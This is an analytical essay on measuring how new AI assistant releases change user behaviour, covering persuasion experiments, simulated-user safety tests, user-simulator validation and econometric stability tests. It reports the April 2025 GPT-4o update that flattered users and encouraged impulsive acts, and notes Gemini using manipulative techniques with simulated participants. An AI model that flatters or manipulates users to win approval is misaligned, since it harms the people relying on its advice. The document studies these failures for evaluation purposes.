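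Cheaper tests measure what a model tries to do, which helps a developer correct its behaviour, but they don't measure how many people change their minds. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never tried to persuade people on clearly harmful topics. Anthropic examined real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance and found sycophancy in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

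The comparison with cards also limits what Google DeepMind could learn, because it measures the effect of talking to Gemini instead of reading the cards. A company replacing one model with another needs to know how the new model differs from the old one.

### Seven minutes and a petition

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has run larger studies, mostly on models that companies had already released. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss politics for about nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people's opinions 3.5 points further on a 100-point scale than an August 2024 version. The researchers estimated that training a model with 100 times as much computing power would add only 3.2 points. A developer therefore can't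 assume that a test of one version still applies after an update, even if the product keeps its name.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did as well as what they thought. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, models including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to persuade people to sign a real petition, while a control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. Conversations lasted about seven minutes. Signing required people to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The effect came mainly from people who already supported the cause.

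Most persuasion tests record only opinions, and the petition experiments suggest that opinions are a poor substitute for actions. In the second experiment, an instruction to supply facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change people's opinions but the worst of eight ways to get them to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for a combination of all the strategies. The correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signing was just 0.18 across the eight strategies, and 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first experiment. With so few conditions, these figures are imprecise, and the second is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.5. Even so, a company that used opinion scores to choose the least influential of several models could easily choose the wrong one.

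### From a session to a year

These trials don't require a behaviour model fitted under old policies, because people respond to the new AI system's outputs. But to predict the effects of a release, the developer must assume that paid participants in one session respond like regular users over months.

Study participants are paid to keep talking, while regular users can close the app. Regular users also know the product's reputation and may have months of experience with it. Someone who has used an assistant for advice for a year may act on its next suggestion more readily than a new user would, or may have learned to ignore it.

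In the opinion study, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month after a single conversation. Regular users have many conversations. The effects might add up, or people might tire of the conversations, as they tired of the warm chatbots in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues.

Unlike ordinary assistants, the models in these experiments also had instructions to persuade. The 19.7 points are therefore an estimate of what a campaign group could achieve if it got people to talk to its chatbot for seven minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that getting people to talk for that long may be hard outside a paid study. The figure doesn't measure how often an ordinary user of the same model will sign something.

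In one part of the opinion study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a behaviour model on 56,283 conversations with GPT-4o to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. They then had other models write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and sent participants the one with the largest predicted effect. With two versions of Llama, an open model, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive on average. Predictions learned from people talking to GPT-4o were therefore good enough to pick out another system's more persuasive replies. With commercial models the average gain was only 0.6 points, perhaps because their possible replies differed less from one another. The experiment didn't test whether the predicted changes in opinion were the right size.

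### Simulated users in distress

Researchers can't ethically expose people in a crisis to an untested model, so OpenAI uses simulated users to test conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. These users are deliberately difficult and have long conversations with the assistant. OpenAI measures the share of the assistant's messages that comply with its safety policies. The August 2026 update to ChatGPT scored lower on this measure than the model it replaced.

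| Share of safe messages | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The share of unsafe messages about self-harm tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%, which was the only statistically significant decline in safety. But when OpenAI tested the new model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable replies in any of the three areas. OpenAI released the update and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

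Several explanations are possible. OpenAI built the simulations around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a model can get worse in them without getting noticeably worse in everyday use. The simulated users may also behave unlike people in distress. Or the live experiment may have been too small to detect the change. Suppose unsafe replies about self-harm occur once in 10,000 conversations and the new model makes them three times as common. With 10,000 conversations for each model, there would be about one case for the old model and three for the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. With 100,000 each, there would be about 10 and 30, a difference very unlikely to be chance. OpenAI doesn't give the size of its experiment.

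Google DeepMind has evidence that simulated conversations can change how the assistant behaves. Gemini used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real ones, and Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how the two groups behaved.

OpenAI used the same kind of simulation a month later for GPT-6 Astra, which did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. This is encouraging, but the test, like OpenAI's replays of logged conversations, covers only what the assistant says, not whether people come to rely on it or feel worse.

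### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a live comparison, or A/B test, a company gives the new model to a small random group of its users and compares them with users who still have the old one. This avoids most problems with paid participants, because real users ask their own questions. OpenAI ran such a test before the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and later published a detailed account of what went wrong.

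After launching GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. The next update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

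Before release, the signals pointed in different directions:

- *Offline evaluations*, including tests of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. None of those that OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy.
- *The live comparison* suggested that users liked the new model. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of replies, and patterns of use.
- *Expert testers* inside the company did not report sycophancy as such, but some thought the model "felt" slightly off. Some worried more about its tone and style.

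OpenAI decided to release an update because its metrics were good, even though a few people had doubts about it. The release began on Thursday 24 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that it did not want the model to behave this way. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

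OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's personality or honesty as reasons to block a release, even when live comparisons look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would revise how it uses feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

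### When a thumbs-up changes its meaning

OpenAI wanted to know whether the update was good for its users, and measured whether they approved of it. This works only if measurement is stable. Let $m$ be the recorded signal, such as a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and let $b$ be what the developer cares about, such as whether the advice was right. The assumption is

$$P_{\text{new}}(b \mid m) = P_{\text{old}}(b \mid m)$$

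This can fail, as in the example of the assistant that judges plans. Suppose users rate each verdict before they know how the plan turns out, and that they prefer approval but can partly tell good advice from bad.

| Verdict | Share who give a thumbs-up | Share of verdicts, old assistant | Share of verdicts, new assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves a good plan | 90% | 45% | 50% |
| Approves a bad plan | 80% | 15% | 40% |
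| Objects to a good plan | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| Objects to a bad plan | 60% | 35% | 10% |

Users give a thumbs-up to 74% of the old assistant's verdicts. Of the verdicts with a thumbs-up, 83% are right, compared with 71% of those with a thumbs-down. Under the new assistant, the share with a thumbs-up rises to 83%. A developer who assumes that the two accuracy rates still hold will calculate that 81% of the new verdicts are right, slightly more than the 80% under the old assistant. Only 60% are actually right, because the new assistant approves many bad plans and users like this approval almost as much as good advice.

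In this example, users respond to each kind of verdict as they did before, so exogeneity holds. A live comparison would correctly measure the rise in thumbs-up ratings, but the developer would still draw the wrong conclusion. To find the problem, the developer would have to check separately whether the advice was right.

The danger is greater when a company trains a model on the same signal it uses to decide on release. Training on thumbs-up ratings favours whatever earns them, including flattery, and a release test based on those ratings will favour flattery too. OpenAI also used other rewards and tests, but users' approval was a factor in both training and the release decision.

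Asking users again later would reveal only some effects. Gausen argues in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that training on short-term preferences can favour features that seem beneficial at first but harm users later. But some people may remain satisfied for months with an assistant that agrees with everything they say. Their long-term satisfaction would measure their approval better than an early rating would, but it wouldn't show whether the advice helped them.

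### What the case leaves open

The GPT-4o update is weak evidence that companies can't predict how people will respond to AI. The people in the live comparison used the new model, so the episode isn't a test of whether responses recorded under an old model carry over to a new one.

The small live trial may have predicted users' approval correctly. OpenAI says it monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, but not which of these changed its mind or whether thumbs-up ratings fell after the release. If most users continued to like the model, the trial predicted their approval correctly and the company was wrong to rely on that prediction. If users turned against the model within days, the trial misjudged approval as well, perhaps because it was too short or because public criticism changed how people saw the model. A longer trial with the same ratings might have helped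 in the second case, but not in the first.

We also can't estimate a failure rate from a single failure. OpenAI had made five earlier updates of this kind to the same model and did not report withdrawing any of them, but we can't count them as successes because subtler problems might have gone unnoticed.

### Large effects and reversible releases

Developers can reasonably defend these tests on the grounds that a release decision seldom requires a precise estimate of influence, only a warning if the effect is large. The company can watch what happens after release and restore the old version if something goes wrong. OpenAI writes that its evaluations won't catch everything and that real use helps to reveal subtle problems. By that standard, simulated users that raise a false alarm about self-harm are still useful, because the false alarm leads only to some extra checking.

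The figures partly support this. Google DeepMind's 10,101 participants were split across three topics, three countries and three groups, which left about 370 people in each combination. The difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of up to 7 percentage points, so the test could detect an effect as large as the 19.7 points in the petition study. It could not reliably detect a one-point effect, which would require about 19,000 people in each group. One percent of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in April 2025 is 5 million people.

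Reversal worked quickly for GPT-4o, and most users had the flattering version for less than a week. But restoring the old model doesn't undo decisions users made on the flattering version's advice, such as leaving a job. Changes in opinion can also persist. The opinion study found that more than a third of the effect of one conversation could last a month. If a company has published a model's weights, it can't fully reverse the release because it can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

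The company must also notice the problem. OpenAI recognised the flattery in GPT-4o within three days because it was conspicuous. If an assistant instead approved slightly more bad plans each month, its ratings might rise a little with every update, and no single live comparison would give the company a reason to reverse one.

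## Testing whether behaviour stays the same, and bounding the error

A company that has released many versions of an assistant can use its logs to check whether a user model fitted under one policy also predicts behaviour under another. It can do this before relying on the model for the next release.

### Leaving out a policy

In a held-out policy test, the developer fits a user model on some policies and checks its predictions against real behaviour under a policy it never saw. With several logged policies, the procedure is:

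1. Set aside all the data from one policy.
2. Fit the model to the other policies, but hold back some of their users.
3. Measure the model's error on the held-back users, and on the users of the policy set aside.
4. Repeat until each policy has been set aside once.

The error on held-back users shows how well the model predicts new people under familiar policies. If the error on held-back policies is much larger, the model does not transfer well. Unless the company assigned users to policies at random, the cause may be either the policy or the people who used it.

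A random split of one policy's log can't replace this test. In the plan example, one model might predict that users act after every approval, and another that they act whenever the plan has at least a 60% chance of being good. Every plan the old assistant approves has a 75% chance, so the models make identical predictions for held-back users, however many there are. But for informed users of the new assistant, the first model predicts that 90% will act and the second that nobody will.

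In *UserArena*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in online shopping. They measured how often several simulated shoppers correctly predicted a real user's next action on a large Asian shopping platform. They then ran the simulated shoppers under two ranking policies and compared the difference in click rates with the result of a real A/B test of the same policies.

| Simulator | Next actions predicted correctly | Share of the real effect reproduced |
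|---|---|---|
| OPTD (Zhao and colleagues' own) | 32% | 71% |
| Customer-R1 | 31% | 19% |
| STA | 29% | 30% |
| AlignUSER | 25% | 2% |
| Shop-R1 | 19% | 16% |

Customer-R1 predicted individual actions almost as well as OPTD but missed four fifths of the policy's effect. Two general-purpose models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, predicted effects that were 158% and 215% of the real size. The comparison covers only one pair of policies, so the ranking could differ for another pair.

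Companies with an archive of live experiments can repeat the check many times. Pasula, Dramiga and colleagues (2026), in *Squoosh Bench*, tested their own company's simulated shoppers on 318 past website experiments. The simulator predicted whether the original page won, the new version won or the result was inconclusive. It was right 84% of the time, compared with 62% for the best general-purpose model. *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (2026) checks simulated trials against 67 past marketing experiments.

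A simulator that has correctly predicted the direction of past effects can help a company decide which ideas to test live, but that record is little evidence that it can predict the size of an effect. Every simulator that Zhao and colleagues compared with the A/B test got the direction right, including those whose estimates were 2% and 215% of the measured effect.

### Unfamiliar shopping assistants

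*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of check to simulators of chatbot users and calls it counterfactual validation. In the study, 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with a chatbot, with about 80% of the tasks randomly sent to a good assistant and 20% to one told to be unhelpful and confusing. People reported frustration more than twice as often with the bad assistant. A simulator passes if its behaviour changes as people's does when it meets an assistant unlike those in its training data. Simulators that drew on the human conversations adapted more realistically than one that had only written instructions.

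Tennenholtz and colleagues extended the data to 13 assistants with different styles. They trained user simulators on conversations with nine of them and tested the simulators on the other four. The table shows two of those four, a terse assistant and a long-winded one.

| | People | Standard simulator | Revised simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message, terse assistant | 11.7 | 25.4 | 11.8 |
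| Words per message, long-winded assistant | 12.0 | 8.8 | 12.1 |
| Negative sentiment, terse assistant | 11.9% | 26.8% | 12.2% |
| Negative sentiment, long-winded assistant | 13.4% | 18.0% | 13.6% |

The standard simulator failed even though people wrote messages of nearly the same length to both assistants. It failed because each training conversation came with a label summarising the whole exchange, such as "easily frustrated", and such labels partly reflect what the old assistant did. The revised simulator estimates the user's state turn by turn and also receives the new assistant's instructions. A large error in a held-out policy test therefore does not prove that people have changed, because the model may have been wrong about them from the start.

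The revised simulator's results are impressive, but they are averages, and matching people's average message length doesn't show that the simulator would buy the same shoes they would. It also exchanged messages with a model trained to imitate the assistants, rather than with the assistants themselves.

### How far past success carries over

Suppose a developer has logs from three assistants that approve 90% of good plans and 30%, 40% or 50% of bad ones. Half of all plans are good, so an approved plan has a 75%, 69% or 64% chance of being good, depending on the assistant. If users know these figures and act only when the chance is at least 60%, they act on every approval from all three. A model that predicts action after every approval will therefore pass perfectly when the developer fits it to any two assistants and tests it on the third. It will fail completely on a new assistant whose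 approvals are right only 56% of the time, because users won't act on any of them.

The three successes support predictions for a fourth assistant that approves 45% of bad plans, but not for one whose approval rate is outside the range of the earlier assistants. The developer should therefore pay most attention to the errors for policies at the edges of that range, such as the most approving assistant so far, because predicting those is most like predicting a policy outside it.

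Andrews and colleagues show how past errors can be used to bound the error on a new policy. Suppose a developer has logs from 20 policies, fits a separate model to each and uses it to predict the other 19, which gives 380 errors. If the new policy comes from the same pool as the old ones, then with a probability of at least 19/21, or about 90%, a model fitted to one randomly chosen old policy will predict the new one with an error no larger than the largest of the 380. Fitting on all policies but one usually gives a better model, but the same theorem then guarantees a probability of only 1/21.

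A developer often designs a new policy to be unlike the old ones, so it doesn't come from the same pool. Andrews and colleagues allow for this with a number $\Gamma$. It limits how much more or less likely any given dataset is to come from the new policy's pool than from the old one. For $n$ policies and models fitted to one policy each, the guarantee becomes

$$\frac{n-1}{n+\Gamma^2}$$

With 20 policies, it is 90% when $\Gamma$ is 1, 79% when $\Gamma$ is 2 and 42% when $\Gamma$ is 5. The developer can't determine the right value of $\Gamma$ from logs, so they have to judge how unusual the new policy is.

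### Responses that shift with the rule

Economists often have only one history to study, in which the rule changed a few times. They can still ask whether people's responses changed at the same moments. Suppose that $z_t$ is what people face in week $t$ and $y_t$ is their response:

$$y_t = \mu + \beta z_t + \varepsilon_t$$

*Exogeneity* (Engle, Hendry and Richard, 1983) gives formal definitions of when an analyst can treat an input like $z_t$ as given. The strictest, super exogeneity, requires that the analyst can estimate $\mu$ and $\beta$ without modelling how $z_t$ comes about, and that both stay the same when the process behind $z_t$ changes. Super exogeneity, too, is always relative to a stated class of changes, as *An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity* (Hendry and Santos, 2010) notes.

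To test it, the analyst first models $z_t$ alone and looks for dates when it shifts, then adds a marker for each date to the equation for $y_t$. If people respond only to $z_t$, the markers will explain nothing further.

In the plan example, $z_t$ could be the share of plans approved in a week and $y_t$ the share of users who act. Suppose an update raises approvals from 60% to 75%. If users still act on every approval, the share who act also rises to 75%, and the estimated effect of a marker for the update is zero. If they now act on only 80% of approvals, the share who act stays at 60% (0.75 × 0.8), so a developer who looked only at that share would see no change. The marker's estimated effect would be −15 percentage points.

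*What Does it Take to Control Global Temperatures?* (2023) used this method on a model of the economy and the climate. Several volcanic variables helped explain the inputs, but none helped explain the response. This is evidence that the response stays the same under shocks like eruptions, but weaker evidence that it would under a new carbon tax.

The test can detect a failure only if the average level of the input shifts, as Hendry and Santos show with simulated data. When they drastically changed every coefficient in a small system but kept its long-run averages the same, a standard stability test detected the change less than 15% of the time. When they shifted only the constants, by five times the size of a typical random error and for a single period, the test detected the shift almost every time. For example, if an assistant that carefully chose which plans to approve, and approved 60%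 of them, began approving 60% at random, an analyst looking for shifts in the approval rate would miss the change. A developer has an advantage over most economists because it knows the dates of its own updates and can add markers for them.

The test also needs enough data. In the simulations in *The Lucas critique and the stability of empirical models*, standard tests with 143 quarters of data detected the change in the output and inflation equations at most 10% of the time, compared with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Detection was about five times as likely when the tests allowed for the change in the size of the random errors.

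Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, concluded that the super exogeneity test cannot detect the problem in small samples. But Rudebusch thought it unlikely that weak tests explained the failure to find breaks, according to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026). Either way, a company with millions of users may have only a small sample for this purpose. If it has changed its policy six times, it has six chances to see whether responses change with the policy.

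### Varying the policy and what people know about it

A developer can create useful policy changes, rather than wait for them, by assigning policies at random, as Meshi and colleagues did. But people must stay with one policy long enough to get used to it. Each participant in that study had four tasks. If the assistant was chosen separately for each task, with a 20% chance of the bad one, only about one person in 600 (0.2⁴) got the bad assistant every time. The data therefore show how people react to bad replies, but not how they behave once they expect them.

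Randomising the policy also doesn't separate people's reactions to the assistant's replies from their reactions to its rule. To separate the two, the developer must separately randomise what people are told, as the music-player experiment did. The developer could do this for the plan assistant as follows.

Researchers write 40 small investment plans, half of them good, so that they know the right answer to each. They recruit several thousand people, who see five plans a week for eight weeks, gain a little money by acting on a good plan and lose some by acting on a bad one. Each person gets the old or the new assistant at random. Within each group, a random half read a true statement of how often their assistant approves good and bad plans. The results for the first week might look like this:

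| Share who act after an approval | Not told the rule | Told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 100% | 95% |
| New assistant | 100% | 40% |

The left-hand column shows that people who don't know the rule respond the same way to approvals from either assistant, so the frozen prediction is right for them. Among people with the old assistant, the statement lowers the figure by 5 points, perhaps because any such message makes people more careful. Among people with the new assistant, it lowers the figure by 60 points. The 55-point difference is the extra effect of learning how freely the new assistant approves.

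The later weeks show how quickly people find out for themselves. If the figure for people who have the new assistant but weren't told falls from 100% to 85% by week eight, it has moved a quarter of the way to the 40% for those who were told. The developer can then estimate both what informed users do and how quickly users become informed.

A short trial couldn't measure the second of these, because a user might need 21 plans to notice the change. Participants making five plans a week would pass that number in week five. Even in a trial that long, the stakes are small and people know they are in a study, so the developer would learn more about the direction and speed of the reaction than about how people decide whether to leave a job. If participants can talk to one another, the researchers should assign whole groups of friends or colleagues to the same condition, or the statement will spread.

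### Bounds when no test is possible

Sometimes a company has to decide before it can run such an experiment. Around 1990, the economist Charles Manski developed a way to handle missing outcomes without guessing each one. The analyst first calculates the full range of answers the data allow, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how much each narrows the range.

For the plan assistant, we want to predict the share of all users who will act on a bad plan after the release. The old figure is 15%.

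- With no assumption about responses, the answer lies between 0% and 50%, because half of all plans are bad.
- If nobody acts after an objection, as in the old log, it lies between 0% and 40%, because the new assistant approves bad plans for 40% of users.
- If, in addition, at most half of users learn the new rule and stop acting on approvals, it lies between 20% and 40%.

The last range is wide but enough for a decision, since every value in it is worse than 15%. A single forecast of 40% would look more precise but wouldn't show how much depends on the assumptions.

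A related method, sensitivity analysis, asks how wrong an assumption would have to be to reverse the conclusion. Let $d$ be the share of users who learn the new rule and stop acting on approvals. The share of all users who act on a bad plan is then $0.40(1-d)$, which equals the old 15% when

$$d = 1 - \frac{0.15}{0.40} = 62.5\%$$

If fewer than 62.5% of users learn, harmful action rises, as the frozen prediction says. If more do, it falls.

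| Share who learn and stop acting | Act at all | Act on a good plan | Act on a bad plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant | 60% | 45% | 15% |
| New assistant, 0% | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| New assistant, 33.3% | 60% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| New assistant, 50% | 45% | 25% | 20% |
| New assistant, 62.5% | 33.8% | 18.8% | 15% |
| New assistant, 80% | 18% | 10% | 8% |

If half of users learn, fewer people act overall than before, but more act on bad plans, so a developer who tracks only total activity would wrongly conclude that harm had fallen. If 62.5% learn, action on bad plans returns to its old level, but the new assistant is still much worse for users because action on good plans has fallen from 45% to under 19%.

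The calculation should use the share who learn among people with bad plans. If inexperienced users account for more of the bad plans and are slower to notice the change, that share could be 50% even when the average across all users is 65%. Harmful action would then be 20% instead of 14%.

Experimental evidence can tighten the bounds. In the invented results above, 40% of people who know the rule still act after an approval. If that rate holds for all users, harmful action can't fall below 0.40 × 0.40 = 16%, even when they all know the rule. The release would then increase harm whatever the value of $d$, so the developer wouldn't need to know how fast people learn.

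### Staged release as measurement

A company can also release a new model to 1% of its users, then 10%, then everyone. If it writes down its predictions before each stage and compares them with what happens, each stage is a held-out policy test of the new policy itself. Early users show what people ask the new model, how they respond at first and which failures are common. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* suggests using the new conversations to retrain simulated users, although this brings back some of the human data collection that simulation was supposed to avoid.

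Early users may differ from later ones. Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* studied an American programme to reduce household energy use, which ran 111 randomised trials with 8.6 million households. Predictions based on detailed data from the first ten trials substantially overstated the effect in the next 101, even though each trial could be sound for its own site. Power companies in more environmentalist areas had joined first, and their customers responded more strongly. Companies also started with the households that used the most energy, so the effect shrank as they included others.

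A chatbot's first volunteers are likely to be heavy users who follow AI news. Suppose 70% of them learn the plan assistant's new rule during the first stage. Their rate of harmful action is 12%, slightly below the old rate of 15%, so the company continues the rollout. If only 20% of later users learn the rule, their rate is 32%. The company can avoid this error by choosing the first users at random from all users instead of inviting volunteers, and by reporting results separately for light and heavy users.

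Random selection doesn't help with effects that take time to appear, such as slow learning by people who rarely use the assistant. The company can quickly see that a user bought a car or left a job, but it may take a year to find out whether the plan was bad. Dependence on the assistant and the loss of skills that people stop practising may take even longer to show.

Other effects, such as the competition between job applicants, appear only when many people have the new assistant. There may also be no publicity until the full release, and $d$ could then jump within days. That jump would make people less likely to act on bad plans, but also on good ones.

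To measure the slower effects, the company can keep a small random group on the old assistant for a year after everyone else has switched. It can also stagger the start dates at random and, like Google in its advertising studies, compare recent and long-standing users of the new version on the same day. Both comparisons can detect a harm only after it has happened, so the company has to decide in advance how many people it is willing to expose to that risk.
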